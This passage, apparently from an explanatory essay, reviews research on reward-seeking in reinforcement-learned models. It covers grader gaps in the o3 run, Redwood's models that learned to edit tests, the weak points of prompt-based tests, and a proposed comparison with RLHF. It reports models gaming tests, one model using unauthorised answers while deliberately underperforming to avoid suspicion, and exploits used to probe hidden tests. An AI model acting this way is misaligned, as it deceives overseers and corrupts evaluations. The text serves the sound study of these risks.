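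Redwood Research supplied a more independent check. It had used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

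The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models must have learned something broader than one trick. How much broader seems to depend on the model, since similar training moved one model's gap by 53 points and the other's by 13. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reported limited transfer of exploits, which is consistent with this.

Redwood's two models also differ from o3 in that their grader rewarded cheating, whereas successful cheating was very rare in the o3 run. They show that rewarding exploits can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but this doesn't explain why o3 became more sensitive without many successful exploits.

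### A cheaper test that disagrees

The researchers also stated the two authorities' preferences directly in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, but the gap didn't consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the later one. When the preferences appeared in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. When they appeared in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48.

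Explicit reasoning about the grader did not clearly increase between the two checkpoints either. It appeared in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts on evaluations designed to provoke reward-seeking, though the late checkpoint searched for grading files more often.

*Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* attributes the disagreement mainly to metagaming. A model that reads about a conflict between its grader and its users may suspect a trap and answer accordingly. The prompt-based test is also fragile. Adding one short phrase to the user's message changed gaps of 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5 in GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. The late o3 checkpoint had also become worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any gap that depends on reading them.

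But the researchers also favour fine-tuning over the prompt-based test because only fine-tuning showed the increase in reward-seeking they expected. That can't be a reason to trust one method over the other, because whether reward-seeking increased is what they are trying to find out. The case for fine-tuning has to rest on the models with known motives.

### What a model means by "reward"

Any of Turner's four readings could fit what o3 wrote about reward. The model may have used the word to mean only doing well, it may have been imitating AIs from its pretraining text, it may have wanted reward as a means to something else, or it may have wanted reward for its own sake.

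The model's vocabulary during the o3 run is some evidence against the loosest reading. OpenAI found that over the run the model used "reward", along with odder words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", more often and increasingly to refer to something outside the task's scenario. But its words don't have stable enough meanings to reveal a motive. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and on five of the evaluations it mentioned "Redwood", apparently as a label for anything to do with AI safety, more often than "OpenAI".

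The habit grew during the run, after pretraining had ended, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. But pretraining may have supplied the idea, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. The references to Redwood, an AI safety organisation, presumably come from pretraining text. In that case, local steering would be enough, because training only had to make an existing line of thought more common rather than discover it by exploration.

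It is harder to tell whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The grader gap doesn't help, because either motive would produce one. In an online discussion of the toy environment, one participant argued that a schemer with long-term plans would not expose itself by following such a crude hint for the sake of one number. A researcher on the project replied that developers rarely retrain a model over something so minor, and that no training had yet taught this one to seem aligned, so it had little reason to hide. The researcher doubted that o3 was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but only because it wasn't capable enough.

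Actions can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a task and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model would do this whether it wanted approval or wanted to avoid modification. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* also describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests, and it could have done so for either reason.

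*Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* reports that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Of these findings, this one comes closest to measuring whether thinking about the grader increases reward. It suggests that it does, although interfering with a network's internal activity can also disrupt abilities unrelated to graders.

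### The missing comparison with RLHF

Neither study of the o3 run compares it with RLHF that used the same amount of computation, so the increase in reward-seeking could come from outcome-based rewards or from any sufficiently long reinforcement learning. RLHF also has a grader, and a policy may gain more from studying a learned reward model than from studying an exact answer checker. Long RLHF might therefore produce an even larger grader gap.

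A fair experiment would start both kinds of training from one base model, use the same tasks and amount of computation, and change only the grader. Comparing existing models such as R1-Zero and InstructGPT wouldn't isolate the effect of the grader, because they also differ in base model, tasks and length of training. The researchers would measure the grader gap before training and at regular intervals. The o3 study has no measurement from before reinforcement learning began, so it can't show how much of the early gap came from pretraining.

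Each kind of training would also need several runs, because runs with identical settings can end with different habits by chance, as happened in Geodesic's simulations. Varying the number of environments as well would test the prediction in *Physics of RL* that reward-seeking spreads further when tasks and graders are more diverse.
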